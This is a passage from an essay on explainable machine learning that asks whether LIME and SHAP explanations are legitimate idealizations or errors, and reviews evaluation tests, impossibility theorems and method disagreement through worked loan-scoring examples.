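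A model can fit the data and predict well but still give the wrong explanation. Juan Durán, whose work Knoks and Raleigh summarize, compares typical post-hoc explanations to Ptolemy's explanation of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. In Ptolemy's system, the planets travelled on small circles whose centres moved around the earth. Astronomers used this system for more than a thousand years because it predicted the planets' positions fairly well, but it was wrong about why they seemed to reverse.

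Those astronomers could only watch the planets, however, while a bank can experiment on its network. Fleisher's comparison understates this advantage. It also lets us demand more of the bank's explanation model, such as predicting how the network will respond to deliberate changes as well as matching its past decisions.

In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) give a procedure for judging explanation models as scientific theories. They follow the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who holds that a theory has to agree with everything we observe but need not be true about what we cannot observe. An explanation model must reproduce the black box's output for every recorded input. Its developers must revise it whenever a new output contradicts it, and document their assumptions and revisions so that outsiders can check them. Müller and colleagues built a rule-based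 model of this kind for a neural network that classifies tabular data, but they do not claim that the rules describe the network's hidden reasoning.

The debt-only model of the income-only network would fail this standard if the records included even one customer with a low income and an ordinary debt. The procedure therefore protects applicants only if the records contain such cases or somebody creates them.

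The standard is also stricter than the one scientists apply to idealized models. The ideal gas law would fail it, because the law gives the wrong pressure for carbon dioxide squeezed into half a litre, but physicists still use the law for thinner gases. An auditor could likewise require the bank to state which changes to an application a LIME model covers, then test the model on those changes.

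## Telling an idealization from an error

Sullivan compares two models that each contain a deliberate falsehood. The ideal gas law ignores the forces between molecules, and people have used it successfully since 1834. A Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution ignored the nitrogen that road traffic deposited more than 5 kilometres away, and the government had to change it. Sullivan asks whether LIME is more like the gas law or the nitrogen model.

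### The nitrogen model

Dutch authorities use a program called AERIUS Calculator to estimate how much nitrogen a planned road or farm would add to protected nature areas. The program stopped counting traffic pollution 5 kilometres from the road but followed pollution from livestock farms much further. According to Sullivan, this limit kept the calculation manageable but put too much of the blame on farms.

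Sullivan dates the model to 2021, but the limit is older. An official committee, the Adviescollege Meten en Berekenen Stikstof, had already objected to it in *Meer meten, robuuster rekenen* (2020). The committee found the country's nitrogen models good enough for national calculations but judged AERIUS Calculator unfit for deciding on individual permits, partly because it treated sectors unequally. Pig Business reported in *Commissie-Hordijk* that the committee's chair thought that if any source deserved a distance limit, it was farms, because more of their ammonia lands nearby.

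The Raad van State, the country's highest administrative court, considered the limit in a case about extending a motorway near Arnhem. In *Minister I&W moet stikstofgevolgen tracébesluit ViA15 beter motiveren* (2021), it found that the minister had no good explanation for treating traffic differently from farms and shipping. The government then adopted a limit of 25 kilometres for every source. In *Problematiek rondom stikstof en PFAS* (2023), the Minister voor Natuur en Stikstof told parliament that the reason was that nobody can reasonably trace nitrogen that lands further away to a particular source. The court accepted the new limit in April 2023.

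Sullivan writes that the modellers later removed the distortion, but the new version also leaves out distant pollution, which the authorities must deal with as part of the national total. The new version is a better falsehood because there is a reason for it and it distorts the comparison between farms and roads much less.

LIME's settings can also distort comparisons. Garreau and von Luxburg got unequal weights for two equally important features. Those weights would mislead a reader who wanted to know which feature mattered more, but not one who only wanted to know which features the model used.

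### Purpose and type

Sullivan's SIDEs framework (separating idealizations from deceptive explanations) starts with the purpose of an explanation. A loan applicant may want to understand a rejection, contest it, or seek recourse, meaning a different decision next time. Suppose the applicant's age counted most against them. A letter offering recourse can omit age, which the applicant can't change, and recommend paying off a debt instead. As an explanation of the rejection, the same letter would hide the main reason. Sullivan accepts the omission if the letter makes clear that it offers advice rather than an explanation of the decision.

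Advice must also account for effects outside the network, such as how paying off a debt changes the applicant's savings. An explanation of the network can omit that effect if the network does.

Sullivan applies the same test to contrastive explanations. Each one names one of many possible changes, and that choice can suit one purpose but not another. Researchers often evaluate recourse by checking whether people understand the network's decisions better. Sullivan thinks they should check whether people can act on the advice.

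The next step is to identify the type of idealization and justify using it for that purpose. Philosophers do not agree on what the types are. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) found "little evidence of convergence" in thirty years of writing on the subject. But two are especially relevant to LIME.

A Galilean idealization makes a difficult calculation manageable. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* explains that the philosopher Ernan McMullin required scientists to be able, at least in principle, to replace such an idealization as science progresses. The 5-kilometre limit fits this description if its purpose was to save computation.

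A minimalist idealization distorts only factors that make no difference, so that the factors that do stand out. Scientists may keep it even when they could remove it. For example, physicists still use the ideal gas law although they have more accurate equations, and those equations justify using it for a thin, warm gas. Sullivan evaluates LIME as a minimalist idealization because LIME's users want it to pick out the few features that drove a decision.

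### Three rules and a verdict

The ideals behind minimalist idealization are simplicity and the isolation of difference-makers. Sullivan proposes three rules for testing whether a method meets them. Let b be the black box, e the explanation model, X all the features of an input, and I the features that e treats as irrelevant.

map: ∀x b(x) = e(x)

The explanation model and the black box give the same output for every input x.

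elimination: ∀Y ⊂ I, b(X − Y) = b(X)

The black box gives the same output after we remove any selection Y of the supposedly irrelevant features.

prob: ∀x P(rule(x)) > t

The chosen rule, either map or elimination, holds for each input with a probability above some threshold t.

When we test whether the features LIME treats as irrelevant really are, we should try removing any selection of them, not only all of them together, because their effects can cancel out. If a network rejects applicants who have high debt or a short job history but not both, LIME can give both features a weight of zero. An applicant who has both gets the loan and would still get it if we removed both, so LIME seems to be right. But if we remove only the debt, the network rejects the application. Testing every selection takes a lot of work, since 20 supposedly irrelevant features allow more than a million, but a random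 sample would catch many errors.

For the last step in the framework, Sullivan recommends asking users what they think the explanation is for and where it stops applying. Physicists recognize what is false in the gas law, but most people who receive a LIME report lack the background to recognize what is false in the report. An explanation that misleads users fails this step, even if it passes every technical test.

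Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP probably fail as minimalist idealizations, because they are likely to distort some difference-makers too. The evidence on map comes from a comparison in which even the best method fell just short of 85 per cent agreement with the black box, and LIME often scored lower. These figures could satisfy prob if its threshold is low, but Sullivan doubts that even 80 per cent is enough to show that an explanation has found the causes of a decision. A developer looking for bugs might accept that uncertainty, but a rejected applicant wants to know the actual reason for the decision, not just the most probable one.

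Sullivan knew of no experiment that directly tested elimination and argued instead from studies of manipulation. In one study, researchers got LIME and SHAP to hide the feature that mattered most to a classifier. Other studies found that small changes to an input could greatly change the explanation.

This evidence does not fully support the verdict. Map requires agreement on all inputs, but LIME fits each linear model to one case and its neighbours, so poor agreement elsewhere is expected. The manipulation studies show that LIME can hide the main feature of a rigged network, but not how often it does so for an ordinary one. Finding that out requires removing features and checking the output, as deletion tests do. Until then, the verdict on elimination should be that nobody has shown LIME to pass it.

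### What the rules miss

Map and elimination catch different mistakes. The network in the earlier example uses only income, and the explanation model uses only debt. Suppose a bank's low-income customers all have large debts and its other customers do not. If the bank tests map only on these customers, the explanation passes. Elimination exposes the error because the explanation treats income as irrelevant, but the network approves a rejected application when the bank changes the applicant's income from low to high.

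Suppose that a network rejects anyone with high debt or a late payment, and that an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the debt passes the elimination rule, because the network still rejects the application when we remove the late payment. But an applicant who pays off the debt will be rejected again because of the late payment. The map rule exposes this error, because the explanation model would approve somebody whose only problem is a late payment and the network would not. Sullivan suggests that an explanation may have to pass both rules.

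Even that is not enough, as the three-feature loan example shows. In that network, high debt and a short job history add 0.6 to the score only when they occur together, and a late payment adds 0.2. Suppose the bank lets LIME name only two features. LIME drops late payment, which has the smallest weight, and the best fit to all eight combinations becomes:

g = 0.05 + 0.3 × (high debt) + 0.3 × (short job history)

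The fit gives applicants a score of 0.65 if they have both problems, 0.35 if they have one, and 0.05 if they have neither. The bank rejects scores above 0.5, so the fit matches the network's decision on all eight combinations and passes the map test. It also passes the elimination test, because removing the late payment lowers the network's score for the applicant from 0.9 to 0.7, which is still a rejection.

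The explanation nevertheless hides the fact that debt and job history act only together. We can see how much it hides by relaxing the assumption that they contribute separately, as physicists do when they add terms to the gas law. If we give the linear model an extra term for applicants who have both problems, the best fit is:

g = 0.2 + 0.6 × (both high debt and short job history)

Adding the extra term reduces the separate weights for debt and job history from 0.3 to zero. This changes none of the network's decisions, but it completely changes the account of how the network reaches them. In a thin gas, by contrast, the extra terms barely change the answer.

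So whether the simpler fit is an idealization or an error depends on the question. It correctly tells an applicant with all three problems which features to work on, because fixing either the debt or the job history would secure the loan. But suppose the bank also uses the score to set interest rates. Based on the fit, a friend with high debt, a late payment and ten years in the same job would expect clearing the debt to lower the score by 0.3. The network's score would stay at 0.3, and the friend would pay the same rate.

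The rules give different results for that second question too. If "output" means the score and not the decision, the fit fails map on all eight combinations, and it fails elimination because removing the late payment changes the score. Sullivan's framework can therefore tell the two uses apart only if the tester chooses the output to suit the purpose. Whichever output the tester chooses, elimination also has the flaw that an explanation naming every feature passes automatically, because it leaves nothing to remove.

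### Páez's objection

Páez thinks it is a mistake to classify explanation models as idealizations of either type. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), he compares very simple explanation models, such as short decision trees, with the toy models that scientists use to get a first grasp of something complicated. He focuses on global models, which describe a black box as a whole, and considers local methods such as LIME less useful. But his argument would also apply to LIME's linear models.

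He first argues that these models are not Galilean idealizations, which scientists hope to remove when they get better computers or mathematics. Nobody hopes to remove the simplifications from a decision tree that explains a network, because a tree with all the missing detail put back would be as hard to follow as the network itself.

Páez argues that these models are not minimalist idealizations either. A minimalist model has to contain the true difference-makers, and in a given context a factor either makes a difference or does not. But the algorithms that produce simple models can usually produce many equally accurate ones, which use different features and weights. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. Páez says these models have "no known ground truth" that could show which of them is right.

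Páez concludes that we should treat a model that approximates a black box as a tool and ask what it enables a particular user to do, because how well it matches the black box cannot explain its value. His examples include a decision tree that researchers extracted from a random forest trained to identify patients at high risk of type 2 diabetes. In a user study, people answered more questions about high-risk groups of patients correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. A developer could use the tree to look for faults in the forest, and a patient could use it to see which habits affect the risk rating. Páez says that to be useful, such a model must approximate the black box reasonably well, and user studies must show that people understand it.

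### A reply on Fleisher's behalf

The argument from multiplicity confuses simple models that explain a black box with simple models that learn directly from records of real cases. Two of Páez's three main examples are of the second kind. One is a set of rules for predicting strokes, and the other is a checklist for judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. On data from 165,000 cases, the checklist used only a defendant's age and past failures to appear in court, yet did as well as random forests that used 64 features. The remark about "many equally good models" that Páez quotes comes from the paper on strokes.

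When several models predict strokes equally well, the records may not show which one captures the causes. An explanation model instead describes a network, which the bank can test. A model that uses only debt and a model that uses only income may be equally accurate for the bank's customers, but the bank can distinguish them by running the network on one application with a large debt and a high income. The network is the ground truth that Páez says is missing.

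Some decisions will still have more than one correct explanation after every test. If a network rejects anyone with high debt or a late payment, and an applicant has both, an explanation can name either one and correctly say that it was enough for a rejection. But the same thing happens outside computing. If two fires reach a house at once and either would have destroyed it, there are two correct explanations of why it burned down. In both cases, the solution is to mention both causes.

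Páez is right that LIME's models are not meant to be temporary, but his reason proves less than it seems to. Putting back some of the missing detail does not turn an explanation model into the black box. The extra term for applicants with both problems made the linear model more accurate, and the model still fits on one line. Luo and Chua (2026) argue that philosophers have set too strict a standard for removing idealizations. They find that physicists check idealizations in at least three ways: within one model, by comparison with another model, and by measurement. A bank that rescores an application is checking by measurement.

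Fleisher has another reply, which applies to both Sullivan and Páez. Strict minimalist idealization distorts only what makes no difference, but Fleisher also accepts models that leave out real influences, as the vampire bat model does. By that standard, LIME may leave out a difference-maker that is not part of the pattern the reader cares about. This makes his position harder to refute but also harder to test. Omitting a difference-maker is no longer a failure in itself, so someone has to specify beforehand which pattern the explanation is about.

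Fleisher and Páez hold similar views. In *Idealization and Explainable AI*, Fleisher says the right idealization depends on the audience. Páez ties a user's degree of understanding to how correct their inferences are. A tool that leads users to correct inferences about changes to an application must get the relevant difference-makers roughly right.

Without that requirement, the idea of a tool is too permissive. Páez says decision subjects benefit most from the diabetes tree because it shows them how to change their lifestyles. But the tree only shows what would change the forest's rating. Whether lowering cholesterol would also prevent diabetes is a medical question, and Páez concedes that such models do not supply the missing causal information. A patient could successfully use the tree to get a better rating and still develop diabetes.

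### Limits that users can check

Anyone with a pressure gauge and a thermometer can tell whether a gas is within the range where the gas law works. The 25-kilometre limit is just as easy to check. LIME's nearest equivalent is its kernel width, but an applicant cannot tell from it how large a change in debt the explanation covers.

R² does not show an explanation's limits either, because it doesn't measure fit outside LIME's sample. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that LIME's explanations "cannot always be trusted". The same is true of the gas law, but its users know when to stop relying on it.

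Physicists also had to find the gas law's limits only once for each gas. LIME fits a new linear model for each applicant, so the bank has to find each new model's limits. Sullivan suspects that this makes LIME a new type of idealization. Scientists usually leave out particulars to describe something general, whereas LIME distorts the network's general behaviour to describe one case. Sullivan suggests calling this "hasty generalization" and adds that a new type would need its own justification.

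For data like the bank's, finding the limits can take little computation. If each of 23 features is either present or absent, there are more than eight million combinations, but only 23 ways to change one feature and 253 ways to change two. The bank could have the network score all 276 altered applications, far fewer than the 5,000 copies LIME often uses, and compare the results with the linear model's predictions. It could then tell the applicant whether the weights hold for any two changes, for only one, or for neither, as long as it also said what it had substituted for each feature, such as an ordinary amount of debt. For larger changes, it could rescore the application and ignore the weights, much as the Dutch authorities no longer assign distant nitrogen to a particular road or farm.

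## Whether the highlighted features are the ones that matter

A bank can easily rescore 276 altered applications, but nobody can try every change to a photo with 50,000 pixels. People who use LIME on photos therefore have to rely on how well it usually works, and Fleisher's comparison with the gas law helps them only if LIME usually finds real difference-makers. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, complains that the vast majority of explanation methods come with no estimate of how often they are wrong. To estimate this, researchers delete the highlighted features, build models whose workings they know, or change a model and check whether its explanation changes too.

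### Deleting the highlighted features

If an explanation highlights the features that matter, removing them should change the output more than removing features at random. This test suits loan applications, because an application still looks normal after the tester replaces a large debt with an ordinary one. With a photo, the tester has to paint over the highlighted pixels, and the result looks like nothing in the training data. The network's output may then change because the picture is strange, even if the network never relied on those pixels.

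Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters. Their network correctly labelled 76.7 per cent of the test photos in ImageNet, a large public collection. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of each photo's pixels with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. But a new network trained on photos altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the drop therefore came from the altered photos being unlike those the first network was trained on, rather than from lost information.

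Their remedy is to remove pixels and retrain the network. An explanation method ranks the pixels in every training and test photo by importance. The researchers replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour, train five new networks on each altered dataset, and measure their accuracy. The further accuracy falls, the better the method has found the informative pixels. For comparison, they also replace pixels chosen at random.

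Hooker and colleagues tried this on three photo collections. Three common methods, including integrated gradients and plain gradients, did worse than random at every level of deletion. Plain gradients measure how steeply the output changes with each pixel. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. They did not test LIME or SHAP. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later applied the test to DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, on a collection of small photos. Accuracy did not drop until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone.

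However, a bad score does not prove that an explanation is wrong, because the retrained network can switch to other information. For example, a debt-only model matched the income-only network's decisions for 900 of 1,000 applicants. If we delete income and retrain, the new network can use debt to reproduce those 900 decisions, even though the original network used only income. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend deleting features at several levels, so that accuracy eventually drops when the last redundant feature is gone.

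A good score can mislead too. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the attribution maps before deleting any pixels. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because blurred maps delete solid patches, whereas unblurred maps delete scattered pixels, whose surviving neighbours still show roughly what was there. On a collection of bird photos, accuracy was 71 per cent after deleting half the pixels at random, but 28 per cent after deleting one random rectangle of the same area. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, so part of these methods' success may come from the shape of what they delete.

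Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels and deleting the rest, which resembles Sullivan's elimination rule except for the retraining. All the methods then scored about the same, so this version hardly distinguished good explanations from bad ones.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured more directly how faithful LIME's and SHAP's feature rankings are on tabular data. It scored them across many similarly accurate models, using a rank correlation on which random attributions get about 0. On California house prices, LIME scored 0.71 and SHAP 0.63, but on wine quality they scored only 0.31 and 0.29. So LIME's rankings contain real information about the model, but how much depends heavily on the data. This is a weakness in current practice, because a user with a new dataset doesn't know which of these two cases it resembles. But the same kind of linear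 model did well on the house prices, so the results don't show a failure in principle.

### Models with known answers

Deletion tests are indirect because nobody has a list of the features that a trained network uses. Another option is to train a network on data in which only certain features determine the right label, then check whether the explanation names those features. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *AttributionLab* that this is not enough, because a network may not use all of those features. They designed images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both relevant to the label, but their network learned to label every training image correctly using only the objects at the edge. An explanation that ignored the centre would have failed the test even though it was right about the network.

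This kind of marking can be unfair to LIME. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) used data with three informative features and seven redundant ones, to which it added varying amounts of noise. It trained a random forest and compared LIME's top three features with the three informative ones and with the forest's own ranking. When there was little noise, the forest relied mainly on redundant features, and LIME agreed much more with the forest's ranking than with the informative features. When there was a lot of noise, the forest had to use the informative features, so the two standards converged. Watson blames many disputes about explanations on the failure to say whether an explanation should be faithful to the model or to the process that generated the data. A rejected applicant who asks about the network's decision needs an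 explanation that is faithful to the model, and LIME did well here by that standard.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by setting every weight in a network by hand. Their main network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters. It takes an image with patches of several colours on a plain background, counts the pixels of each colour, and reports the most common colour. The researchers therefore know that every pixel in a patch matters equally, and whether it counts for or against the answer. If the answer is "red", for example, red pixels count for it and blue pixels count against it.

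DeepSHAP highlighted the right pixels but got many of their signs wrong, giving positive weights to some pixels and negative weights to similar ones nearby. A developer could still use such a map to check whether the network looked at the patches or the background, but not to find out which pixels supported the answer. LIME's result depended on how the software divided the image into superpixels. If one superpixel covers both red and blue pixels, LIME has to give them a single weight, however many samples it uses. The user can fix that by choosing better superpixels, but only if they know or suspect where the important boundaries are.

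Zhang and colleagues point out that a method that fails such a test on one simple network is not reliable for all networks, but a method that passes may still fail on others. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) therefore offer a collection of small tests in *XAI-Units*, each for one kind of behaviour. In one test, the weight of a continuous feature depends on a category, as when salary matters more to a credit score for old clients than for young ones. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), including LIME's co-inventor Ribeiro, recommend that developers test new methods against known answers before anyone relies on them.

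But even when we know a model completely, we can't always say what the right attribution is. Lee and colleagues give expected attributions for simple "and" and "or" rules but not for logical formulas in general, although their networks compute those formulas exactly. Similarly, for the three-feature loan network, a benchmark that used debt's average effect, 0.3, as the correct answer would penalize LIME for giving the applicant the more useful 0.6. So a tester has to choose which question an attribution should answer before there is a right answer, just as a scientist has to choose an idealization's purpose before anyone can judge it.

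### Changing the model

An explanation of a trained network should look different from an explanation of a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95 per cent of those labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

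Plain gradients passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which alters the gradients by discarding negative signals, failed. Its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the network. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomized several parts of the network, so someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed that the attributions had changed. But the correlation between the old and new attributions, counting their signs, fell to zero almost immediately.

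A map that stays the same whatever the network has learned carries no information about the network, so it cannot be an idealization of it. Such a map would fail in principle, and the charge of rationalization would be correct. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the check for this can mislead, because its outcome depends on the task and the data. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed the check.

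Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the explanations from DeepLift SHAP, a SHAP method for neural networks, change when the network's weights are randomized. LIME should pass too, because it works from the network's scores. But the test is easy to pass, since even a method that printed new random numbers each time would produce different explanations for different networks.

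It is hard to make an explanation change when it should, and only then. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, LIME tended to rank the same feature first for different models of similar accuracy, which may be correct if they all rely on that feature. Patel changed how one feature was represented and found that LIME's attributions changed while R², the usual measure of fit, stayed essentially constant. A user who monitored only the fit would have missed the change.

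Sullivan notes that people can also rig a biased model so that LIME and SHAP give harmless-looking explanations. An applicant who suspects the bank of discrimination therefore should not rely on the bank's LIME report, and needs someone independent to test the network itself.

### The impossibility theorems

Experiments can only show how a method does on the models that researchers happen to try. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal *PNAS* published in 2024, proved a limit that no amount of extra sampling removes. It applies to attribution methods with two properties:

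- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a baseline, such as a set of past customers.
- **Linearity.** If the model simply adds up separate contributions from each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own contribution.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires that the feature can take a range of values around the applicant's, and that the baseline includes at least one customer whose value is outside the range the user is asking about. Finally, the class of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with straight-line behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

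A simplified example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose two networks score applicants on debt alone and reject anyone who scores above 0.5. The applicant owes $40,000. Half of the customers in the baseline owe $10,000 and half owe $90,000.

| Debt | Network A's score | Network B's score |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $35,000 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| $40,000 (the applicant) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
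| $90,000 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For both networks, the average baseline score is 0.5, so SHAP gives the applicant's debt an attribution of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. But if the applicant pays off $5,000, network A approves the loan, while network B gives an even worse score. Nobody can tell from the attribution which network the bank has. Conversely, if network A scored the customers who owe $10,000 at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the baseline average would be 0.7 and the attribution would change from 0.1 to −0.1, even though its scores near the applicant stayed the same. The full proof uses linearity to extend this to many features, and adjusts the model far from the applicant until the attributions match.

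Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users of such methods may do no better than random guessing, in a specific sense. Suppose a user reads the attribution and decides whether a small increase in debt would raise the score. Sensitivity is the probability of saying yes when the score would rise, and specificity is the probability of saying no when it would not. Somebody who tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, and somebody who always says yes gets 1 and 0. Both add up to 1. The theorem says that for any rule based only on the attributions:

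specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

So the sum never exceeds 1. Because both quantities refer to the worst model in the class, the theorem means that people who use SHAP on real networks have no guarantee of being right more than half the time unless they know more about the network. They may still do better in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that, for one family of very simple models, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction more than a quarter of the time on average.

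SHAP's attribution of 0.1 still correctly measures how far the applicant's score is above the average. The theorem therefore shows that attributions fail to answer some questions, including the ones applicants most often ask, but it does not show that false models cannot give understanding. A physicist can trust the gas law between two measurements because real gases behave smoothly there, and a bank could similarly trust the direction of SHAP's attribution if it knew that its network's score never fell as debt rose.

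The theorem does not cover LIME. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists LIME as complete only under certain conditions, and Bilodeau and colleagues treat it as a local approximation, which has a different weakness in that it may not hold for changes beyond its neighbourhood. But LIME's default version for tables can also miss small changes. With the four equal bins from the earlier example, debts of $35,000 and $40,000 fall into the same bin, so LIME cannot show the effect of moving from one to the other.

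Bilodeau and colleagues tested LIME and the other methods on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. One task was to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the network's output, and the other was to tell whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the correct answers by changing one feature at a time, by up to 10 per cent of its range, and recording the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular tasks but failed on others, and on images every method was close to guessing.

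LIME probably did better on tables, and worse on images, than it would in normal use. For tables, the researchers drew LIME's copies close to the original and did not use bins, which suits questions about small changes better than the default settings do. For images, they asked about single pixels, whereas people normally use LIME with superpixels.

More recent evidence also suggests that SHAP is worse at identifying the direction of a feature's effect than its importance. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) strengthened or weakened 116 internal features of a language model and compared the effects with SHAP's attributions. The correlation was between 0.26 and 0.28 for importance, and not reliably different from zero for direction. The weights of a simple linear classifier did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

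*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of all the features can be both faithful to each model and stable across equally good models. If income and debt are interchangeable in the data, one training run may produce a network that relies more on income and another a network that relies more on debt, so faithful rankings of the two networks must differ. This is not a problem for an applicant, who asks about only one network.

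### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define exactly what they want to know and then query the model until they can answer it. Suppose we want to know whether changing one feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. We try n random values within that range and conclude that the feature matters only if we see a change larger than ε. This test never reports an effect that does not exist. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, the probability of finding a real effect is at least:

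1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, a 5 per cent change in the feature and a 1 per cent change in the output, five queries give a probability of 92 per cent. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that reaching a probability of over 90 per cent takes about 20,000 queries, four times the number of copies LIME often uses. The user also needs some idea of L, because a network whose output can change very suddenly needs more queries.

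The bank hardly needs LIME, then, to answer a question about one named feature. LIME is more useful when nobody knows which of many features to ask about, because its list can suggest which ones to test first. For this, it only has to be right more often than a random choice of features would be.

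## When explanation methods disagree

A bank that uses both LIME and SHAP to find out which features to test may get two different lists. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies to learn how common such disagreement is. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict.

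### How often methods conflict

Nearly all the interviewees thought that weight sizes from different methods could not be compared. They saw a conflict when two methods gave different top features, put them in a different order or gave them opposite signs. Krishna and colleagues based measures of disagreement on these criteria. Feature agreement is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both match. They also calculated rank correlations.

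"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compares six methods. LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP's values by fitting a linear model, both switch features off and on. The other four use gradients: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients at many points near the input), integrated gradients, and gradient × input (which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value). The data were criminal records from the COMPAS dataset, German credit applications, news articles and photos.

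For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Feature agreement was higher, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven features, so two random lists would share 71 per cent of their features on average, and no two lists could share less than 60 per cent. The methods disagreed more on the credit data, which have 20 features, and more still on text. For the news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

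LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much better on photos. Their top regions overlapped by 95 per cent, and 92 per cent matched in sign, 85 per cent in rank, and 82 per cent in both. However, the regions came from maps outlining the objects in each photo, so there were probably few to rank. Random sampling does not explain most of the conflicts elsewhere, because the researchers used enough samples for the explanations to stabilise.

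More recent work also finds conflicts. *XALIGN* (2026) compares LIME with two versions of SHAP on German credit data. The methods gave similar patterns for the length and size of the loan but did not always agree on the direction of a feature's effect. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, SHAP gave two similarly accurate models different top features in 10 to 12 per cent of comparisons, while LIME almost never did. In nearly all of those comparisons, LIME and SHAP must therefore have disagreed about the top feature of at least one model. A single method can also produce conflicting explanations. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, traces these conflicts to the choice of what replaces the deleted parts of an image.

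Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions. For each pair of methods, Krishna's team picked the defendant for whom the two rankings were most alike, but participants still answered 68 per cent of the time that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Participants who had to choose often preferred KernelSHAP. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better fitted their intuitions.

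Choosing between explanations by intuition is risky even if both methods test the network properly. A data scientist who keeps the more plausible explanation is selecting it for a reason unrelated to what caused the network's decision, much as the shoppers praised the knit of their stockings when the knit had not caused their choice.

Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent of responses described arbitrary rules or no solution, therefore represents 12 of 14 people.

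### Different neighbourhoods, different questions

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer an account of why the methods conflict. They prove that eight popular methods, including these six, all do the same thing, which is to fit a linear model to the black box near one input:

g* = the g in G that minimizes the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)

Here f is the black box, G is the set of linear models, x₀ is the input and ξ is a random change to it. The loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f after that change. The methods differ only in the changes and the loss they use.

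| Method | Changes to the input | What the linear model must match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | switch features off, using LIME's kernel | scores |
| KernelSHAP | switch features off, using SHAP's kernel | scores |
| Plain gradients | add tiny random amounts | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | add larger random amounts | slopes |
| Integrated gradients | scale all features between zero and their actual values | slopes |
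| Gradient × input | scale all features very slightly | slopes |

Even a black box that is itself linear can produce what looks like a serious conflict. Suppose that a bank's model calculates a risk score as follows, with debt and account balance in thousands of dollars:

score = 0.15 + 0.01 × debt + 0.1 × late payments − 0.02 × balance

An applicant owes $30,000, has made one late payment and has overdrawn their account by $6,000, so the score is 0.67. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad give the model's weights. The other four methods give each weight multiplied by the applicant's value for that feature, if a feature counts as "absent" when its value is zero.

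| Feature | Applicant's value | Plain gradients, SmoothGrad | The other four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 30 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Late payments | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Account balance | −6 | −0.02 | 0.12 |

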